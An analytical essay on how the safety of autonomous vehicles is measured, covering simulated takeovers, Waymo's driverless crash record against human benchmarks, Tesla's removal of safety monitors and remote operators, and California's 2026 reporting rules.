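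Critics can reply that companies weaken other safeguards when they rely on a human backup, as Uber's delayed braking shows. But that is a reason to stop companies from trading one safeguard for another. LaCelle goes further, writing that systems relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. He gives no crash figures for the comparison, and one of his reasons, that drivers have no formal training in their automated systems, applies much more to customers than to professional safety drivers.

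Koopman shares many of the critics' worries but reaches the opposite conclusion about testing. He would prohibit testing without a person on board until the vehicle is safe enough to deploy, and he expects the industry to need highly skilled safety drivers indefinitely. Testing an empty prototype would spare an operator the blame for its hazardous failures, but it would expose pedestrians to all of them.

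Another answer is to measure how reliably safety drivers catch the software's hazardous failures, since confidence is only a problem if it is unwarranted. Measuring the miss rate (the share of these failures that drivers don't catch) precisely would be expensive, but a company can plan for a pessimistic figure. Google's first filing, in which drivers prevented all 13 of the simulated collisions, is consistent with a miss rate as high as 21%. At that rate, a supervised fleet would match Templeton's ordinary driver, who has one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles, only if its software had a hazardous failure no more than once every 105,000 miles. A company that assumed a 1% miss rate would accept one every 5,000 miles.

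Crude checks can also reveal the worst problems cheaply, as Uber would probably have found if somebody had watched the footage of Vasquez.

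## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

Developers use counterfactual simulation to estimate what the automated driving system (ADS) would have done without a takeover. They replay the scene in software as though the safety driver had never touched the controls. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover probably prevented a crash.

A reliable simulation would separate takeovers that corrected a hazardous failure from precautionary ones, which would solve much of the problem with supervised testing. But it has to predict how other people would have reacted if the driver had not taken over, and companies have published little evidence that they can do this well.

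### How to replay a takeover

One of the most detailed public descriptions is in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers the company's driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's procedure has five steps:

1. Load the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
2. Run the driving software from that point and calculate where it would have taken the car over the next few seconds.
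3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user, who at this stage moves exactly as in the recording.
4. If it does, replace that person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would react to the simulated car, and check again.
5. Grade any remaining contact by how likely it is to injure somebody, given what collided, how fast and at what angle.

Step 4 matters because the recording shows how people responded to the safety driver. In Waymo's example, the test car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't trying to cross, so the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind therefore has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows down while the car behind repeats its recorded movements, the two will overlap, although a real driver would probably have braked.

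In its simulations, Waymo ran the software version that was driving at the time of the takeover. A newer version might have done better, but partly because engineers had already learned from those takeovers.

The results give an estimate of the hazardous failure rate, f. Suppose a fleet drives n miles and the ADS causes C crashes. If q₁ is the chance that the first takeover prevented a crash, q₂ the chance that the second did, and so on, then

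f ≈ (C + q₁ + q₂ + …) / n

If a simulation's output is yes or no, each q is either 1 or 0. Precautionary takeovers have a q of 0, so they add nothing to the sum.

### What the simulations found

Google's first filing with California included 13 simulated collisions, or one prevented collision every 33,000 miles, compared with one reported disengagement every 1,200 miles. With only 13 events, the 95% range for prevented collisions is about one every 19,000 to 61,000 miles. Google did not blame its software for any of its real collisions in that period, so these failures did not show up in the crash record alone.

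Google simulated only takeovers that drivers had initiated, so this estimate leaves out the 272 disengagements in which the system detected a problem and handed over control. Some of those might also have ended in a crash if nobody had taken over.

Waymo's study was much larger. It covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 takeovers ended in contact in simulation. In two of the real contacts, the simulation suggested that the collision would have been worse without the takeover. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcomes, so its published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated:

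| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reverses into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The real contacts were mostly rear-end collisions, and in all of these another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A safety driver can do little to prevent that. Angled collisions are more dangerous, but safety drivers prevented nearly all of them. Anyone who looked only at real crashes would have concluded that the main problem was being hit from behind.

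Waymo expected no injury from 30 of the 47 contacts. The other 17 had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury or worse, and eight of them were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. None reached the two highest severity classes. Even if every simulation was right, the absence of such collisions in 6.1 million miles shows only, by the 3/n rule, that they would happen less than once every 2 million miles.

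One of the real contacts happened in a driverless car. Without it, the supervised miles produced these rates:

| | Contacts | Miles per contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened, with safety drivers | 19 | 321,000 |
| What the simulations predict without them | 46 | 133,000 |

Removing the safety drivers would have made contacts about 2.4 times as frequent, or roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times allowing for chance. For contacts with a significant risk of injury, the number would have risen from between three and five to 16. (The uncertainty comes from the two real contacts that Waymo reclassified.)

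The effect is even larger without the rear-end collisions. Safety drivers prevented 25 to 27 of the remaining 31 contacts, so they failed to prevent 13% to 19%, far more than the 1% a company might like to assume. But some of these contacts were trivial, such as a person walking into a stationary car, and drivers may have tried harder to prevent serious ones.

The rate f counts only crashes that result from something the ADS does, so these contact rates aren't quite estimates of it. Nearly all 47 contacts, including the eight most serious, involved a mistake by another road user. The Waymo car was turning across another vehicle's path or moving over in front of it in only six of the simulated contacts. Counting just those six would put f at about one per million miles. That seems too generous to the ADS, because a good driver avoids many collisions that other people start, and Waymo's safety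 drivers did avoid them.

### Predicting other people's reactions

The outcome of a simulation can depend on a fraction of a second in another driver's reaction time. Suppose the test car would have braked to a stop from 30 miles per hour, with another car following 55 feet behind at the same speed. If both cars brake equally hard, the second one uses up 44 feet of the gap for every second its driver takes to react, so it hits the test car if the driver takes more than 1.25 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1 second stops 11 feet short, while one who takes 1.5 seconds causes a collision.

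A simulation that gives every driver a 1-second reaction time would record no collisions in 100 repeats of this scene. If one real driver in ten takes longer than 1.25 seconds to react, those 100 repeats would produce about ten collisions. A better simulation would run the scene with the whole range of reaction times and record an average of 0.1 collisions per repeat.

For its published results, Waymo used the simpler kind of model, which produces a single response to each situation. The company acknowledged that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events simulated as harmless might have been collisions, for example if the other driver had been distracted.

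The second kind of error could easily matter more. Waymo found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Since 27 did end in simulated contact, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, counting routine ones. If the apparently harmless ones had an average crash risk of one in 1,000, they would add about 27 contacts and double the number that safety drivers prevented. Many were probably as uneventful as switching the system off at the end of a trip, so the true average may be much lower. A model with a single reaction time can't measure it.

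Analysts also have to judge what kind of person they are simulating. In the head-on collision simulated in Waymo's study, somebody was driving the wrong way late at night and hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved. That is plausible, but a more alert driver might have avoided the collision.

These choices can largely determine the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, tested four academic driving programs in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. They ran 656 pairs of simulations, first with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and then with vehicles that could react. Collisions that weren't the program's fault fell from 195 to nine. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed vehicle drove into the program's car because it was no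 longer where it had been in the recording. Collisions that were the program's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

The drop to nine may be too large. The reactive vehicles braked according to the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how one car follows another. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) reports a pilot simulation in which that formula's default settings produced no contacts because the simulated drivers kept such large gaps. The researchers had to vary the drivers from timid to aggressive to get realistic behavior. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

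Rare behavior is the hardest to simulate accurately. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared simulated crash rates with real ones. A model based on a power law, which allows for more extreme behavior than a bell curve does, came close to the real rates, while a bell-curve model consistently underestimated them.

Simulated sensor data can cause errors too. Once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, it needs camera views that no real camera recorded. Li and colleagues generate these views from a three-dimensional reconstruction. Their images are more realistic than those of earlier simulators, but even on the recorded path, one program's score for detecting objects fell from 0.38 with real images to 0.27 with generated ones. Errors in the generated images may therefore cause some simulated crashes. To account for this,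 the researchers mark when the car is close enough to its recorded path for the images to be reliable, and 36% of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic happened outside those periods.

### Early takeovers and unnoticed failures

A simulation is most reliable when the safety driver takes over at the last moment, because it then has to predict only a second or two. Good safety drivers take over early to protect the public, which makes their takeovers harder to judge because the simulation's errors grow with time. If the model gets another car's speed wrong by 3 feet per second, that car will be 6 feet out of place after two seconds and 24 feet after eight, which is more than the length of most cars.

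An early takeover can also change the scene so much that the dangerous moment never occurs. *Fractional Collisions*, by Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues at Nuro (2025), describes a safety driver who gives way to another car even though the test car has priority, so the other driver goes first. In the replay, the ADS goes ahead because it has priority, and the other car appears to cut it off, although its driver was only responding to the safety driver giving way. For takeovers like this, a company could report a range of possible outcomes or say that it can't tell what would have happened.

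Replaying takeovers also can't reveal a mistake that the safety driver missed and that ended well by luck. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a second method, in which the company reruns whole recorded drives with the software it wants to test. This covers far more miles and can find problems at moments when nobody intervened. But the simulated car soon drifts from the recording, whereas in supervised driving the software was in control almost all the time. Waymo uses both methods and doesn't consider simulation alone enough to decide that a car is ready.

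Roy-Singh and colleagues reran 250,000 miles of Nuro's recordings with one version of its software. They found six conflicts that the ADS had started and estimated the chance that each would end in a collision. Added together, these chances gave an expected 0.4 collisions with injuries and 1.7 with only property damage, or about one collision every 120,000 miles. The researchers note that replayed road users can behave unrealistically and inflate the estimated risk. They accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem.

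### Checking the predictions

Nuro's researchers also tested their model of human reactions on 82 real scenes from a study that had put recording instruments in volunteers' cars. Seventeen of the scenes had ended in a collision and 65 in a near miss. The model predicted 17.15 collisions, while a cruder model, in which people never brake, predicted 34. The researchers didn't use recordings from Nuro's own test cars, partly because safety drivers react faster than most people and partly because takeovers interrupt the events that the model is meant to predict.

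The close match depended on the mix of scenes the researchers had chosen. The model predicted 12.6 collisions in the 17 scenes that had really ended in one, and 4.56 in the near misses, so the two errors almost canceled out. They chose about four near misses for every collision, whereas the full database had 15. With 17 collisions and 255 near misses of the same kind, the model would have predicted about 30 collisions instead of 17. The error would be smaller if the near misses they left out were milder, which they may have been.

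In a second test, on dashcam videos of 131 collisions and 37 near misses, the model predicted only 79 collisions. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the unusually high share of collisions in the videos, and conclude that an accurate total requires a representative mix of scenes. A company's takeovers are unlikely to be representative, since cautious drivers intervene in many mild situations.

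The most convincing check would be to remove the safety drivers and compare the actual crashes with the prediction. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) compares Waymo's 2020 study with the company's first million driverless miles, in which its cars had 20 contacts and no reported injuries. At the 2020 study's rate, a million miles would produce between seven and eight contacts. The actual number was more than two and a half times as high, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

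The simulations could still have been right, because the software had changed and Waymo's driverless service had expanded from Arizona to California, where crashes were more common. Song and colleagues counted 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo's supervised cars in California from 2015 to 2019, about five times the rate of real contacts in the Phoenix study. Favaro and colleagues also report that none of the 20 driverless contacts was related to an intersection. The 2020 rate implies two or three angled collisions per million miles, but even if that rate was right, about 8% of stretches of a million miles would have none.

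Comparing real crash rates before and after a company removes its safety drivers can't replace this check. Chen and Shladover found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often per mile than the supervised test cars there. Removing a competent driver shouldn't make the same software safer, so the difference probably comes from differences in company, software and routes.

For a fair test, Waymo or another company would have to publish a prediction for particular roads and a particular software version just before it removes the drivers. At the rate in the 2020 study, 2 million driverless miles would produce about 15 contacts, so a prediction that was too low by half would be obvious. Checking the prediction for the most serious collisions would take longer, because the supervised miles in that study included only seven contacts with airbag deployment, or about one every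 870,000 miles.

A company could run another check much sooner by starting simulations at random moments when nobody took over and comparing the simulated car's path with the real car's. This would test the simulator in ordinary driving, though it might still make errors in emergencies. Waymo also uses closed-track tests to confirm that its simulated cars brake like real ones.

### Who controls the evidence

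Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because the company owns the recordings, the driving software and the simulator, and chooses the model of human behavior. Waymo's model is proprietary. Its study lists every contact by type and severity, which is more than most developers have published, but it includes diagrams of only the 11 that involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or an airbag. Readers can't check any of the disengagements that Waymo classified as harmless, although a small error in those classifications would change the result most.

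No regulator appears to require companies to simulate their takeovers and report the results. California's disengagement rule required companies to report the cause of each takeover but not its simulated outcome. European rules come closer. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems that includes two models of a careful, competent driver. Simulating these drivers in situations such as another car cutting in shows which collisions an automated car should be able to avoid. A European Union regulation from 2022 expresses its safety target as an accident rate per hour. As Wang and colleagues describe them, neither regulation requires companies to estimate what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't intervened.

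A regulator could request recordings of a random sample of takeovers, including those the company considered harmless, and have an independent laboratory simulate them with its own model of human drivers. If the laboratory and the company disagreed, the regulator would at least learn how much the estimated failure rate depended on the choice of model.

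## Taking the safety driver out of the car

When a company decides whether to remove its safety drivers, it doesn't yet have a driverless record to judge by. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of miles without a safety driver, and Tesla had driven a few hundred thousand.

### Deciding before there is a record

Waymo approves each new version of its software and hardware separately. The company says it tests every candidate version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behavior and the operation of the service. The results go into the company's safety case. Its stated goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk," which is a judgment rather than a crash rate.

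Some of the evidence comes from comparisons with human drivers. Waymo compares its cars' collision avoidance with that of a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, a higher standard than the average motorist. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with a Waymo car in place of one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

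Software that doesn't drink or speed will rarely start the kinds of crashes that people start, so the perfect score is less informative than the 82%. Both results come from crashes that human drivers caused, so neither covers mistakes that software can make but almost no human would.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging by keeping a foot on the brake. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

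Waiting for more evidence also has a downside, since human drivers go on crashing in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying earlier would prevent more harm. That is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but it holds only if the cars are already safer than people, which a company can only predict before deployment.

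### Waymo's driverless record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
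| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo had about 183 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,024. With that many crashes, random variation in the counts leaves a plausible range of about 79% to 85% for the true reduction, so any large error would have to come from the human benchmark.

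Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police reports and state estimates of how far people drive, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the company operates. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

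The benchmark counts each vehicle involved in a crash rather than each crash. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate per vehicle with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as everyone else even if its cars crashed just as often. Waymo includes its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The adjustments affect the size of the reduction but don't change the conclusion. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Without San Francisco, it would be about 73%. The city's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and it accounts for more than half of the crashes that human drivers would have had. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference.

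Another reason for caution is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). The human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so being safer than average doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a careful person in a new car.

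Insurance data partly address the point about old cars. In a study of 25 million driverless miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Robotaxis are also often empty, which could lower their injury figures because fewer people are inside to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag deployments show the same 82% reduction.

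An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. It analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but more in Austin.

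By contrast, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. Both findings could be right, because police-reportable crashes include many minor ones, and the institute's data ended in 2024, probably before Waymo had driven most of its 21 million miles in Austin.

In Waymo's simulations of its Phoenix takeovers, angled collisions were the type that safety drivers prevented most often. Without safety drivers, however, Waymo's cars had only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 for human drivers. The software has presumably improved a great deal since 2019, though the simulations may also have been too pessimistic. Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than the 169 for human drivers, and these now make up about half of its injury crashes.

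There is still little evidence on deaths. At the 2013 national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It had three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

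The record also combines many software versions. Most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, but a few weeks of poor driving after an update would still barely change the overall record.

The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the episode, so it would not have counted as an injury crash even if the comparison had included freeways.

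### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors, employees who rode along, often in the passenger seat, where they had fewer controls than a safety driver. It removed them in stages:

- On January 22, 2026, it began running some cars without a monitor.
- In April, it launched in Dallas and Houston.
- In July, it expanded to Miami, Orlando and Tampa.
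- On September 3, it introduced the Cybercab in Austin, a robotaxi whose production version has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals.

Some cars had safety monitors for longer. A monitor was aboard one car when it crashed in Austin in March 2026, and EVwire counted about 657 Teslas in the San Francisco Bay Area that still had safety drivers in mid-2026. Tesla doesn't have permission to offer paid driverless rides in California.

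Tesla can't simply put a safety driver back in the production Cybercab if it finds a problem, because nobody inside can take over. The US highway safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit on the day the service began to examine how Tesla had certified the Cybercab under federal standards, many of which assume manual controls. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000.

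### "Zero notable incidents"

On July 22, 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents." He said the results supported Tesla's reliance on cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo uses, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*.

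Even if nothing had gone wrong, 380,000 miles would be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, Tesla could be 95% confident only that incidents happened less than once every 127,000 miles. Templeton's ordinary driver would have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a police-reported accident, and an 83% chance of avoiding an injury accident.

The distance was also a small part of the roughly 2.4 million miles that Tesla's paid robotaxi rides had covered by the end of June (Juurikas, 2026), so somebody from the company was in the car for most of those miles.

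Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three minor crashes from May, apparently all in cars without a monitor. In Dallas, a Tesla turned into a parking lot at 5 miles per hour and hit a metal chain across the entrance. In Houston, a remote operator drove a Tesla into a tree stump. In Austin, a construction truck reversed into a Tesla. Elluswamy said the reported incidents had involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary," but that describes at most the Austin crash.

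Fox Business doesn't report a definition of "notable." Elluswamy may have meant crashes that hurt somebody or caused serious damage, which would be a reasonable category if Tesla had defined it in advance. Waymo has similar categories for injury and airbag crashes, but it publishes the criteria and a list of the reports that meet them.

The Dallas crash suggests that minor incidents still matter, because a system that can't detect a chain might also miss something more important. Eight months earlier, in September 2025, a Tesla with a monitor aboard had hit another metal chain while turning into an Austin parking lot. The damage was slight both times, but the software had apparently made the same kind of mistake.

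Some of Tesla's critics also made mistakes. Electrek responded to Elluswamy's claim by citing at least 17 incidents in government documents, but a monitor was aboard in all 17, so none happened during the 380,000 unsupervised miles.

### Crashes with and without a monitor

Federal rules require companies to report crashes that happen while an ADS is driving. Tesla initially marked every description of its crashes as confidential, arguing that disclosure could help competitors and cause it financial harm. It released the descriptions in May 2026.

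Many of the crashes were clearly other people's fault. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes each of those from July 2025 to March 2026:

- In six, somebody else ran into a Tesla that had stopped.
- In three, a Tesla was moving when an SUV hit it from behind, a car reversed into it or a dog ran into its path.
- In six, the ADS drove or scraped the car against something stationary, including a utility pole, a trailer hitch and a parked tow truck. One of these followed a punctured tire.
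- In two, a remote operator was driving.

The monitors failed to prevent several slow collisions with stationary objects. These might have been hard to stop from the passenger seat, or too minor for the monitors to notice in time. The reports don't show how many worse crashes the monitors prevented, because they cover only crashes that occurred.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, tallied the filings through September 2026. It counted 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. The table combines this tally with an earlier estimate by Electrek, which Grzelewski (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*:

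| | With monitors, to early 2026 | Without monitors, to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Miles per crash | 57,000 | 83,000 |
| 95% range | 34,000–105,000 | 56,000–130,000 |

The ranges overlap, so the figures don't show that the cars became safer when the monitors left. The miles aren't quite comparable either, since the first column counts only paid miles. The software, vehicles and cities had also changed. To measure the monitors' effect, Tesla would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without monitors, and compare crashes that a person in the car could have prevented.

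Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, an increase Motorhead emphasizes, but mileage rose even faster. The fleet drove about 1.6 million miles between the July earnings call and the end of September, four times as far as it had driven without monitors before the call.

The crash rate fell from one every 42,000–63,000 miles before the call to one every 90,000–107,000 miles after it, depending on how many of the July crashes came before the call. Chance could explain some of that improvement, but there is no sign that the cars crashed more often per mile in late summer.

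The driverless Teslas don't look bad on injury crashes, the measure that Waymo emphasizes. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24, in which somebody needed hospital treatment. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, which would mean six or seven in 2 million miles. Waymo's own rate would mean one or two.

This comparison is rough, because Tesla's cars may use quieter streets and many of their miles were outside Austin. One injury crash is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 360,000 miles to one every 79 million. But the comparison doesn't support the claim in Motorhead's title that the robotaxis have become less safe than human drivers.

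We can learn even less from the first Cybercab reports. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes four crashes in driverless Cybercabs and four in versions with a steering wheel, brake pedal and human supervisor. Loynds doesn't give the distance either group had driven, so their crash rates can't be compared. The speeds also varied widely. One filing involved an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, while another, from Florida, involved a passenger car at 53 miles per hour and listed injuries as unknown.

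Crash counts also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists three videos and no crashes. The agency hadn't yet decided whether the allegation was true, but if it is, a fleet could speed through school zones every school day for months without adding to its crash record.

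### Customers as safety drivers

Tesla has far more miles from customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system that it bases its robotaxi software on. The Chinese article *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), about Tesla's results, reported that active subscriptions reached 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year. Tesla claims that people using the system have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

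Tesla's method addresses some common objections. Tesla counts a collision against the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. It reports highway and city driving separately. It also compares customers using the system with people who drive Teslas manually, as well as with the average American driver, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to newer cars.

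But customers choose when to switch the system on, and they probably avoid conditions in which it has frightened them. If they take over more than five seconds before a crash, that crash counts as manual driving. Like the claim that the system is seven times safer than an average driver, this one is about the combined performance of the software and the owner watching it.

Motorhead argues that the system's record is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance systems were on in 950 reported crashes in which airbags deployed, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, while subscriptions grew much less. But subscribers may be driving more with the system on, and the share of those miles in cities, where driving is more complex, rose from 36% to 42%. A crash rate per mile for each kind of road would be more informative than the growth in crashes or subscriptions.

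Even a real increase in the crash rate wouldn't show that the software had become worse. Improved software could make owners less attentive and so lead to more crashes for a while, an effect Koopman and Osyk call the valley of degraded supervision. A falling rate would be equally ambiguous, since owners might be watching more closely after Tesla tightened its driver monitoring.

Tesla's decisions suggest that it didn't consider miles driven by customers enough to justify a driverless service. Many customers were already using the system when Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, yet it put monitors in the cars and waited seven months before it began removing them. That seems a sensible precaution, though it is somewhat inconsistent with using customer statistics to promote the technology.

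### When supervision moves outside the car

After taking the safety driver out of a robotaxi, a company can still have a crew follow it in a chase car and watch how it behaves. The crew can warn colleagues or help after a breakdown, but unless they have a remote control, they can't brake the robotaxi in time to prevent a crash. The miles may count as driverless even though the company pays a crew to watch each car.

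Remote staff can supervise more cheaply than safety drivers because one person can help many cars in turn. Their role varies by company. According to Electrek, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote assistants never drive its cars but offer guidance, which the software may accept or reject. Specially trained staff can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo told Markey that they had never done this outside training.

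Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that Tesla has acknowledged to lawmakers that it allows remote driving. Motorhead counted five Tesla robotaxis that had crashed by September 2026 while a remote operator was driving. Four of them had already stopped or couldn't continue on their own. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021.

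The crashes for which details are available happened at low speed. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help because the car wouldn't move forward. The remote operator drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, and somebody suffered a minor injury. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. A monitor was in the car during both crashes. In Houston in May, the operator was trying to get the car out of a dead-end road when it hit a stump at 2 miles per hour.

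A remote driver has a harder job than someone in the car. The video may arrive late, the cameras may not show a low obstacle, and the driver can't feel the car begin to climb a curb. Remote drivers also take over mostly when the software is already stuck, so they get a disproportionate share of awkward situations. A high crash rate in those conditions wouldn't necessarily mean they were careless.

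Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often remote takeovers end in a crash, because the company doesn't disclose how many times remote operators take over. Crash reports contain only collisions, so every takeover in them ended in one, as Loynds and Electrek both note. Five crashes would be one in 200 if remote operators had driven the cars 1,000 times, but one in 20,000 if they had driven them 100,000 times.

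The reports can make it hard to tell who was driving. Motorhead found that Tesla had classified its ADS as engaged in all five crashes, and that two of the reports mentioned the remote driver only in the written description. NHTSA's public charts now sort crashes by the type of automation the company reports was engaged, so a reader who looks only at the totals might blame the software for a remote driver's mistake.

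Waymo doesn't give a rate for remote assistance on its safety page, where it says its cars request help in "certain challenging or uncommon situations." The best-known figure comes from Cruise, whose founder, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. That figure is too old, and Cruise's system too different, to estimate the rate for Waymo or Tesla today.

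Remote help affects what a driverless record measures, though less than a safety driver does. A remote assistant usually joins after the car has detected a problem and requested advice, so the assistant has little chance of catching a sudden failure that the software hasn't noticed. A driverless record therefore shows the consequences of such failures, which a safety driver might have prevented.

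A crash record is less informative about situations that a car can handle only with help. A robotaxi that stops safely in front of a confusing construction site and waits for advice may have an excellent crash record, but it still needs somebody to respond. To show how independent the software is, a company would have to publish how many times per mile its cars request help, how often a person drives them remotely, and what happens when help doesn't arrive.

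## The rules that replaced disengagement reports

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. They took effect the same day, according to *USA*, a notice from the product testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland. The rules allow larger autonomous vehicles for freight and public transit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

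The rules replaced the annual disengagement report with several narrower reports, most of them monthly. The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare, so most of the new reporting began on August 26, 2026.

### What companies have to file

The testing rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, and the matching rules for commercial deployment require these reports:

| Report | Who files it | How often |
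| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures that made a safety driver take over | Companies testing with safety drivers | Monthly |
| System failures in Level 3 vehicles | Companies with a deployment permit | Quarterly |
| Immobilizations | Companies testing without safety drivers | Monthly |
| Immobilizations of Level 4 and 5 vehicles | Companies with a deployment permit | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Companies testing with or without safety drivers | Monthly |
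| Automated miles | Companies testing with or without safety drivers | Monthly |
| Automated miles | Companies with a deployment permit | Quarterly |
| Crashes in California | All of them | On federal deadlines |

The first item is the closest replacement for the disengagement report. Its full name is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure." The California DMV defines this as a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited." During supervised testing, a company must report each time a safety driver takes over in response to such a failure.

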